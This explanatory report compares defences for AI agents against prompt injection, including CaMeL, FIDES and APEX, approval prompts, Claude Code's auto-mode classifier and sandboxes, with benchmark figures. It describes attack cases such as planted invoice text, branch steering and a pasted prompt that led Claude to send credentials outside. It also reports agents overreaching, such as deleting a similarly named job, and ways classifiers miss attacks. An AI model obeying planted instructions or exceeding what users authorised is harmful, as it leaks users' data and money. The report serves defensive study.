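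Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) advises government departments that different uses of agents need different levels of control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, level of autonomy and context. This duty covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but would not normally cover a personal email assistant.

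### The rules applied to the email assistant

The rules differ most on actions that change something without sending data to a stranger. Read literally, the Rule of Two requires supervision before an assistant moves an email to a folder, because the assistant has read untrusted text, can see private data and is changing the mailbox. Yet Meta's example lets the assistant write to trusted recipients without approval, although a sent email is much harder to undo than a folder change. The agencies' reversibility test would give the assistant more freedom to move emails between folders. A developer can use the Rule of Two to identify actions that an attacker could control, then use reversibility to help decide which of those need a person's approval.

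The table translates the rules into user-role levels. At Level 5 the assistant may act without asking, and at Level 4 it may prepare the action but the user must approve it. "4 or 5" means the level depends on how serious the developer judges a mistake to be. In every row except the last, the assistant has read strangers' emails in the same session.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Exposure | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | NVIDIA | Six cyber agencies |
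|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox, with links and images blocked | Nothing to undo, unless the user acts on a false summary | Private data, but no way out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5, if the mail isn't sensitive |
| Move emails to folders | Yes | An attacker could hide a message from the user | 5 | 4 | 4 or 5 | 5, if the mail isn't sensitive |
| Reply to a trusted contact | No | Private data could go to the wrong friend or colleague | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
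| Write to a new address | No | Private data could go to the attacker | Draft only; the user sends it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Delete emails permanently | Only from a backup | An attacker could choose what to delete | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pay a known supplier under €100 | Sometimes | The amount comes from an email, but the account is fixed | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Pay a new account | Often not | The amount and account both come from an email | 5, if the payment can't carry a message | 4 | 4 | 4 |
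| Pay a bill from the power company's own billing system, having read nothing else | Sometimes | Only the power company can write the bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

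## Separating trusted plans from untrusted text

Under NVIDIA's taint rule, one email from a stranger makes every sensitive tool require approval for the rest of the session. Developers can avoid this by splitting the work so that the model choosing the actions never reads the email. The assistant as a whole then has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, but the stranger's text cannot directly start a payment.

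Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's answer must also be safe, for example by containing no links that could leak data. The researchers assume that an attacker can deceive the model, and they rely on ordinary software to contain the damage. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so all six of their patterns limit what an agent can do.

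### Six patterns

| Pattern | What the system settles beforehand | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A list of allowed actions. The model matches the user's request to one of them and never sees the result | Requests that aren't on the list, and tasks that depend on what an action returns |
| Plan, then execute | The tool calls and their order | Changing course because of something it reads |
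| Map-reduce | A separate model for each document, which may return only a restricted answer such as yes or no | Reading documents together, or passing on details that don't fit the answer format |
| Dual model | A planning model with tools, and a second model that reads untrusted text and has no tools | Letting the planner see what the text says |
| Code, then execute | A complete program, which can include conditions and loops | Handling situations the program doesn't cover |
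| Context minimisation | An action based on the user's request, after which software deletes the request from the context window | Using the user's exact words when it writes the answer |

Most of these patterns leave the attacker some influence. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, a plan fixed in advance stops text in a calendar entry from adding a recipient, but the text can still change what the boss receives. Map-reduce is stricter. If an assistant uses it to search a folder for this month's invoices, the most a malicious file can cause is its own miscounting as an invoice.

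A short list of harmless-looking tools isn't necessarily safe either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still make it find private files and move them to a public drive.

Context minimisation deals with text in the user's own message. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the software turns the request into a database search and then deletes the customer's message, the attempted persuasion is no longer in the model's context when the model writes the quote.

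### How CaMeL pays an invoice

In April 2023, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the dual-model pattern for assistants with access to private data. The planning model refers to untrusted text only by a label, such as "email summary 1", and ordinary software fills in the contents later.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner calls the second model to find the address, but text planted in the notes makes that model return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

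Their own system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025) describes its three parts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and checks each tool call against a policy.

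Suppose the user of the email assistant says "pay the invoice Anna sent", where Anna is a gardener in the user's contacts. The planner might write this program:

```
anna  = find_contact("Anna")
email = latest_email(sender=anna.address, about="invoice")
bill  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
send_money(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording its sources and who may read it. Anna's address counts as trusted because it comes from the user's own contacts. The email comes from outside, so it is tagged untrusted, and the amount and account number that the quarantined model extracts from it inherit that tag.

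If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statement, that instruction may completely control the quarantined model's output, but the model has no tool for forwarding anything. The planner never receives the instruction, and the program has no line that sends a statement. The attacker can change only the amount and the account number.

The policy for payments has to deal with those two values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a strict example:

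$$\text{pay} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted}).$$

The assistant may pay only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted data. This rule blocks the automatic payment of Anna's invoice, so the user would have to approve it. A looser rule could allow payments under €100 to an account that the user has already saved for Anna. Planted text could then inflate the invoice to €99, but the money would still go to Anna.

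Neither rule can verify that the invoice is true. If Anna charges €90 for work that was never done, the tags are all correct and the looser rule allows the payment. If the user hasn't saved an account for Anna, someone who has taken over Anna's mailbox can send a false invoice with their own account number, and the user may approve it. The interpreter can show that the number came from Anna's mailbox, but the user would have to ask Anna some other way to find out whether Anna wrote it.

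### Results with and without CaMeL

*APEX* (October 2026), which presents a competing design, compares CaMeL with an unprotected agent, with both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One test, AgentDojo, has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. The other is part of the ASB benchmark, in which the agent has access to both legitimate tools and tools controlled by the attacker.

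| Benchmark | Measure | Unprotected | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed, no attack | 88.7% | 76.3% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed during attacks | 73.8% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| ASB | Tasks completed, no attack | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| ASB | Tasks completed during attacks | 71.2% | 72.1% |
| ASB | Attacks that succeeded | 59.8% | 13.8% |

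An agent protected by CaMeL completed about 12 fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unprotected agent when nobody was attacking. During attacks it completed no fewer, because the attacks also disrupted the unprotected agent's work. CaMeL did worse in its original tests, completing 67% of AgentDojo tasks according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). A better planning model may explain the improvement since then.

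Some attacks succeeded against CaMeL, whose guarantees cover only what its policies forbid and assume that the tools can be trusted. ASB breaks that assumption, which may be why CaMeL did so much worse there. When an automated attacker revised its texts on a selection of ASB cases, its success rate rose from 10.8% to 26.3% against CaMeL and from 41.0% to 86.3% against the unprotected agent.

A fixed set of attacks can't show CaMeL's main advantage, which is that no wording in an email can add a step to a program the planner has already written. In the same AgentDojo comparison, Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text for the model, scored better than CaMeL. Attacks succeeded against Spotlighting 0.16% of the time, and it completed 94.8% of tasks when there was no attack. But Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat Spotlighting more than 95% of the time.

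### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's FIDES system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), has a similar aim but lets the planner work one step at a time. It uses information-flow control, an established security method in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. FIDES uses one label for integrity (whether the data can be trusted) and another for confidentiality (who may read it).

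When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software combines their labels. Let $R(x)$ be the set of people allowed to read $x$, and $W(x)$ the set of people who could have written it. For a text that draws on both $x$ and $y$,

$$R(xy) = R(x) \cap R(y), \qquad W(xy) = W(x) \cup W(y).$$

If the user and Anna may read one email, and the user and an accountant may read another, only the user may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either email could have influenced the summary.

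FIDES then applies two rules before a tool call. The first allows a consequential action only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision to take it. The second protects confidentiality by allowing data to go only to people who may read it. With the second rule alone, planted text could still make the assistant send an email, but only to people who may read its contents.

Simple labelling would be as restrictive as NVIDIA's taint rule. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in named variables and showing the planner only the names. The planner can still read trusted results, such as the time a message arrived, and use them to adjust its next step.

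Sometimes the plan depends on the hidden text. If the user says "check my last three emails and add any meeting request to my calendar", the planner can have a quarantined model check for a request and return only yes or no. An answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. An attacker could still invent a meeting request to trigger the step the user described, but can't fit a new instruction into the answer.

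Costa and colleagues define which tasks need this kind of exception. Let $D$ be all the contents the agent might find, and $S(d)$ the sequences of actions that would complete the task if the contents were $d$. A task is data-independent if

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

so at least one sequence works whatever the contents turn out to be. "Send me my last three emails as a chat message" is data-independent because the assistant always reads three emails and sends them. The meeting task is data-dependent because the right actions differ according to whether anyone has asked for a meeting.

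The next table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, rules off | Ordinary agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (team chat) | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

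With the rules off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. The rules therefore provide the security, and hiding untrusted text in variables recovers some of the usefulness lost to the rules. The travel tasks are an exception because many of their tools could run after the agent had read untrusted data, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

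The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore covered every route the benchmark's attacks would take. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If it marks a field as trusted and an attacker finds a way to write to it, the rules will let the attack through.

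Better models won't recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks these tasks because an attacker could have written the file.

### Checking the whole plan or the final action

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step after using a lot of time and computing power. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of every state it could pass through, and a standard verification tool searches for a path that breaks a rule.

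This allows rules about the order of actions. In one example, a security team's agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident response team's approval. If a program has no approval step, the tool returns the path that breaks the rule, and the planner tries to repair the program. The method can reject some safe programs because it treats a loop as if it could run any number of times. It also can't check facts that become known only while the program runs, so CaMeL's own checks remain in place.

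*APEX* takes nearly the opposite approach, letting the agent plan as it reads untrusted text and checking its proposed actions just before they take effect. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the user's request into a "contract" that lists the permitted actions and how the agent must arrive at each detail. For Anna's invoice, the contract might allow one payment, with the amount and account number taken from her latest invoice. When the agent proposes a payment, the system recalculates both values from the records of earlier tool calls and blocks the payment if either differs from what the agent proposed.

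The system also plants unique random markers as decoys in parts of the text that the agent has no reason to use for its task. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information it wasn't supposed to, so the system blocks the action.

No attack succeeded against this design on five benchmarks, including AgentDojo and ASB, and 0.56% of attacks succeeded on a sixth. On AgentDojo it completed 86.6% of tasks when there was no attack, two percentage points fewer than the unprotected agent. Three automated attackers that revised their attacks also failed. The contract provided most of the protection on ASB, where attacks succeeded 57.6% of the time with the decoys alone, almost as often as with no protection.

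These results are much better than CaMeL's, but they depend more on a model's judgment. The formal guarantee assumes that a model writes the contract correctly and chooses correctly when several values could fit it. Planted text can't influence the contract, because the model writes it before any arrives. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that the contract permits. If the user asks for a reply based on an email thread, an attacker who writes in that thread can influence what the reply says. Anna's false invoice is a similar case.

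### Agents that use a screen

Separating plans from untrusted text is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. An email tool has a clear purpose and a labelled field for the recipient, so a policy can refer to both. A click might log in, delete a file or buy something, depending on what is under the cursor. Such agents also normally look at the screen before each step, so the planner would read whatever an attacker had put on it.

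*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planner write one large program with branches for everything it expects might appear. A separate vision model answers the program's questions about the screen, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the program follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan covered situations that didn't arise.

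The protected agent retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five separately written plans worked, and with one plan it was 28%. Someone who wants a bill paid can't safely run five plans and keep the best result, so 28% is closer to what a user would experience. Most of the performance difference between protected agents came from the planner, which suggests that better reasoning models will raise these figures.

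Attackers can't add a step to the program, but they can influence which of its branches the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advert that looks like a cookie notice could lead the agent to click through to the attacker's website, because the program already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first model's answers. Their attacks got past both checks. Making the checks stricter also blocked harmless actions.

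### When the text has to choose the action

The request "read this page and do what it says" conflicts with the principle behind these designs, because the user wants untrusted text to trigger actions. Whoever writes the page can choose any action that some version of it could lead the assistant to take, and no arrangement of planners and quarantined models can change that. The developer can only limit which actions a page can trigger. Without a limit, an attacker who writes the page can use every tool the assistant has.

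A fixed menu is one way to make $A$ smaller. Costa and colleagues suggest letting a quarantined model choose among scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email, and passing only its choice to the planner. In OpenAI's example of the altered wiki page, a menu could include "install a listed security update" but not "switch off two-factor authentication". This would block the attack, but it would also block any legitimate instruction that the developer hadn't put on the menu.

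A small change in wording can determine whether a task fits this approach. Willison's 2023 proposal began with a request to "update my TODO list with action items from that latest email from Julia". A dual-model assistant can do this because it only copies text to a list, and the user decides later how to act on the items. *APEX* gives "execute the TODOs in this email" as an example of a task that no contract can fully specify beforehand. It proposes that the user state who may give instructions and which actions they may authorise, and approve any change to those limits.

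How much people lose when the plan is fixed depends on how often they want tasks in which the actions depend on untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would rarely face such tasks, so fixing its plan would limit it little. This fits AgentDojo's office tasks, of which 5% are data-dependent, but not its banking and Slack tasks, of which over 40% are. Coding agents probably need even more freedom, since they have to respond to error messages and follow instructions they find in a project.

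Existing benchmarks may also understate the loss, because they favour defences that ignore what the agent reads. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of five kinds of task in which the agent has to act on what it reads. They tested eight defences, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast all at once. Those that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

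Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about CaMeL and FIDES. Planning without untrusted content protects strongly against planted instructions but severely restricts the agent when its decisions depend on what it reads. Letting the planner read that content brings back the original risk.

### What the designs take on trust

Qu and colleagues also propose a way to check what a defence leaves out. They compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions a machine can run. A correct compiler preserves the program's meaning, and a secure agent should likewise preserve the user's intent all the way to the final action. They call this intent-to-execution integrity and divide it into four properties:

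- Instruction integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from the user, or from content the user has told the agent to follow.
- Data flow integrity: private data goes only where it is allowed to go.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant text doesn't change the agent's decisions.
- Tool integrity: each tool does only what its maker says it does.

They argue that the four properties are sufficient because, at each step, an agent either reasons, prepares a tool call or runs a tool, and an attacker has to corrupt one of these. None of the 11 defences they examined fully provides all four. They credit CaMeL with full instruction and data flow integrity but neither of the other two.

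The gap in tool integrity matters most for agents that use add-ons written by strangers. CaMeL can check that the assistant passes the right invoice to a payment tool, but not whether the tool secretly sends a copy to someone else. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 agent skills that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A sandbox can limit what a bad tool reaches, but the tool can still misuse the access it needs for its job.

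Attackers can still manipulate a model's judgment because some model has to read the untrusted text. Even a quarantined model with no tools can write a misleading summary. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't check the agent's final answer, so an instruction hidden in a document can reappear in the summary and the user may follow it. They recommend scanning answers for suspicious instructions and links, but such a scanner can miss attacks, as other classifiers do.

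Even the two properties that CaMeL does provide depend on the quality of its policies. Someone has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and contradictory rules. A rule that is too strict causes constant approval requests, while one that is too loose can allow harmful actions even when the interpreter enforces it correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that policies take work to maintain and that users may tire of approving requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has struggled with such policies. He doubts that ordinary users should have to think about them and hopes for well-chosen defaults instead.

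Data can also leak through an agent's behaviour. If a program sends one harmless web request for each unpaid bill, the website's owner can count the requests to learn how many unpaid bills there are. FIDES restricts where the data itself can go, but Costa and colleagues accept that an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent uses, because preventing all such leaks would rule out too many useful actions.

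CaMeL, FIDES and the contract design all treat the user's request as trusted, which makes pasted text especially dangerous. If a user copies a stranger's email into the chat, any instructions in the email go straight to the planner, the model these designs are meant to protect. Tallam and Miller suggest giving uploaded files their own label so that policies can stop the files' contents from triggering irreversible actions. The same label would work for pasted text if the user marked it or the software could recognise it.

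Labels can't stop a user who intends harm. If a jailbreaker supplied both the pensioners' addresses and the fake bank message, every value in the program would come from the user, so the interpreter would find nothing untrusted and send the emails. Unless the planner refused to write the program, only limits that apply to every user, such as a daily cap on emails, would limit the attack.

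## Human approval, action classifiers and sandboxes

Designs like CaMeL keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, but in products such as Claude Code, the same model reads untrusted text and chooses the actions. Their vendors therefore ask a person to approve actions, have a second model check them, or restrict what the agent can reach.

### When products ask

According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, an action in an account that the user has connected to ChatGPT, such as a mailbox, may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Examples include sending a message, deleting a file, changing security settings and making a purchase. ChatGPT may then show a card with the app and the proposed action, and the user can decline, allow it once or, in some cases, allow similar actions in future. ChatGPT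 may also refuse a sensitive action without asking the user. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a stricter rule for the company's Work agent, which asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

Logins need more protection than a yes-or-no approval. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent with its own browser on a remote computer. When the agent reaches a sign-in page, it pauses, and a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser, so the agent's model never receives it and planted text can't make the model reveal it. But a hijacked agent could still use the account once the user has signed in, including during later tasks, until the sign-in expires.

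### Why frequent prompts lose value

Claude Code originally asked for approval before most file changes and commands. Users soon paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

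Since most commands are probably harmless, Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous ones. A research company gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop is consistent with fatigue, but even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands, so asking less often would not have been enough. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and people may do better with their own files. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual.

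Approval works best when approval prompts are rare, specific and easy to understand, and come before an irreversible step. For the electricity bill, a good prompt would show the amount, the supplier's name and whether the user has paid that account before. The software should take these details from the tool call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading description.

Whether an approval prompt is understandable depends on the user. Anthropic expects most programmers to recognise a command that deletes files, but doesn't expect this of people who use Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work. For them, it prefers a fixed boundary that needs no technical judgment.

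A request for approval can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code in a downloaded project run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

The tester study suggests that approving every action, as at Level 1, gives little protection in a long coding session. Approval suits Level 4 better, where the email assistant would find and check the bill on its own and ask for approval once, before paying.

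### A classifier in place of the person

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with two automated checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first as a probe that scans each tool result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like planted instructions, the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to the user's request.

The second check is a classifier that reviews what the agent is about to do. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project folder without the classifier's approval, partly because programmers can review edits later. Most other actions need approval, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no tool results, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might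 make a bad action sound reasonable.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured the errors in both directions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
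|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Overreaching means doing more than the user authorised, without any attacker involved. In one case, a user asked Claude to cancel a job, and it tried to delete the one with the most similar name. The classifier's 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

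Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most of the classifier's blocks can be mistakes, because dangerous actions are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. If each block produced a prompt, users might soon learn to override them. Auto mode instead instructs the agent to find a safer way, and prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If Claude Code is running with no user to prompt, it stops at that point.

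Later tests gave very different error rates because they used different actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, it missed 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

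*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) reports the least favourable result. In a test of deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (19.8%). A Claude model judged which actions went too far, with human checks, and reasonable people could disagree about many of them. Still, the result fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier's main weakness is judging whether the user has consented.

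Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and people with riskier work may have preferred manual approval, so this comparison is weaker evidence for auto mode than the tester study.

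All this evidence concerns programming, but in October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An email assistant depends heavily on the kind of judgment the classifier is worst at, since "sort out my bills" could authorise a reminder, a payment or a complaint. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes changes.

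OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which checks actions that would take the agent outside its sandbox. In one sample, OpenAI found that manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Auto-review rejected seven of those actions, and the agent found a safer way to continue after four, leaving three interruptions. These figures show how many interruptions the feature prevents, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were safe.

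OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company also monitors all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra outside OpenAI for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. For businesses that connect to the model through their own software, OpenAI stops the task.

### Do the two layers fail together?

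Anthropic says that the probe and the classifier "compound", because an attack has to get past both and the classifier never receives the text that misled the agent. How much the second layer adds depends on whether it catches the attacks that the first one misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{probe misses}) \times P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{probe misses}).$$

The last term is the classifier's miss rate for attacks that got past the probe. If the layers fail independently, this equals its miss rate for all attacks. That is why the two layers in the earlier example, which each miss one attack in 20, together let through only one in 400. If both layers miss the same attacks, one in 20 gets through and the second layer adds no protection.

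Hiding tool results from the classifier removes one cause of shared failures, but it doesn't help with attacks that look routine to both layers, such as the forged €90 bill.

The tester study lets us check whether another pair of safeguards, the person and auto mode, are independent. The table shows what each did with the 1,053 dangerous commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
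| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. The commands that got past auto mode were therefore also harder for people to spot, so the two safeguards did not fail independently. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

Researchers could run the same check on the probe and the classifier. They would collect attacks that the probe misses, insert the harmful tool calls into recorded sessions, and compare how often the classifier blocks these calls with how often it blocks those from attacks that the probe catches. They would insert the calls because a well-trained model rarely makes them, which leaves the classifier with little to judge. The test should also include attackers who can revise their text while both layers are on, since they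 will look for weaknesses that the layers share.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The test is good evidence that the whole system resisted those attacks, but it provides almost no evidence about how the system's layers work together.

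Both layers also judge the agent's actions by what the user asked for. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to send the employee's login credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier would have found nothing unusual, because the instruction came from the user. The company has since designed auto mode never to approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request, but this works only if the classifier detects the transfer.

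### Limiting what a successful attack can reach

A sandbox could have prevented that loss by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the connection to the outside address. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why Claude Code's sandbox restricts both files and network connections. Without network restrictions, a hijacked agent could send out any private data it was allowed to read, and without file restrictions, it could alter files elsewhere on the computer to get around the network restrictions.

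In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stayed inside it no longer needed approval. A sandbox can therefore support Level 5 for work that stays inside it, with Level 4 approval for anything that leaves.

Most containment reduces the damage from a successful attack without making the model harder to mislead. If two in every 1,000 attacks succeed and each success costs the victim €2,000, then 1,000 attacks cost €4,000. A €50 spending limit cuts the total to €100, though two attacks still succeed. The table shows how other measures reduce the loss.

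| Measure | What an attacker could get without it | What an attacker could still get |
|---|---|---|
| File sandbox | Any file the user can open | Files in the folders the user has shared |
| Network allowlist | Data sent to any server | Data sent through an approved service |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Long-term access to the whole account | Access to one task until the credential expires |
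| Total spending limit | All the money the assistant can reach | The amount of the limit |
| Logged-out browsing | Purchases and messages in the user's name | Whatever an anonymous visitor could do |
| Undo | Permanent loss of deleted or altered files | Temporary loss, if someone notices in time |

A network allowlist can also make attacks less likely, because an agent that can't open unfamiliar websites can't read instructions planted there. The spending limit has to cover total spending, since with a limit of €50 per payment, an attacker could still take the same €2,000 in 40 payments.

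An allowlist of network addresses can be less restrictive than it looks. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and its allowlist included Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The software allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on the list. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry the virtual machine's own temporary credential. It advises developers to treat each address on an allowlist as permission to use every function available there.

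In that case, the virtual machine worked as intended, but the software Anthropic had written to control its connections failed. Anthropic likewise found across its products that widely used isolation software held up, while its own additions had flaws. Isolation also prevents companies' security software from monitoring what the agent does inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export records afterwards, but can't use them to watch the agent live.

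Real credentials can stay outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for a separate program, which checks each request before adding the real credential. The program can, for instance, block changes to every branch of the project except the one the user chose. A hijacked agent could still damage that branch, though programmers can usually restore an earlier version.

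OpenAI offered logged-out browsing for the agent in its Atlas browser, which let it use websites without the user's accounts. For Claude's browser extension, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Both measures suit research better than tasks that need those accounts, such as paying bills.

Sandboxes generally protect coding agents better than email assistants. A coding agent can do much of its work offline on a copy of a project. An email assistant needs the private mailbox and a way to send messages, so any sandbox it can work in also contains most of what an attacker wants. For an email assistant, limits on recipients, payments and deletions are more useful than a sandbox.

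### Three products compared

The table compares how much ChatGPT's connected apps and Anthropic's browser and coding agents are allowed to do. Its sources are OpenAI's page on app permissions, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Claude Code documentation.

| | ChatGPT with connected apps | Claude in Chrome | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | Low-risk actions run without asking. Others may need approval | Automated checks replace most prompts in the newer side panel | Automated checks replace most prompts in interactive sessions |
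| Most the user can unlock | All supported actions, for some apps and accounts | No approval prompts or automated checks | No classifier and very few prompts |
| What stays restricted | Actions that OpenAI's safety protections or the user's workplace forbid | Purchases, new accounts, financial trades and permanent deletions | Anything on the user's or company's list of forbidden actions |

All three usually start between Levels 4 and 5. They do routine work alone and involve the user when an action seems risky, although a model often determines which actions count as risky. The six national cyber agencies recommend less autonomy than this, because they want designers or operators to decide which actions need a person's approval.

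OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on payments. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment or booking. Claude in Chrome may not make purchases in any mode, so it could find an electricity bill but not pay it. The ban is safer if it works, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it enforces each prohibition. Software could block a payment page fairly reliably. Blocking another prohibited action, "completing instructions from emails or web content", requires recognising planted instructions, which is the basic difficulty in preventing prompt injection. In the mode without automated checks, the model presumably has to recognise them on its own.

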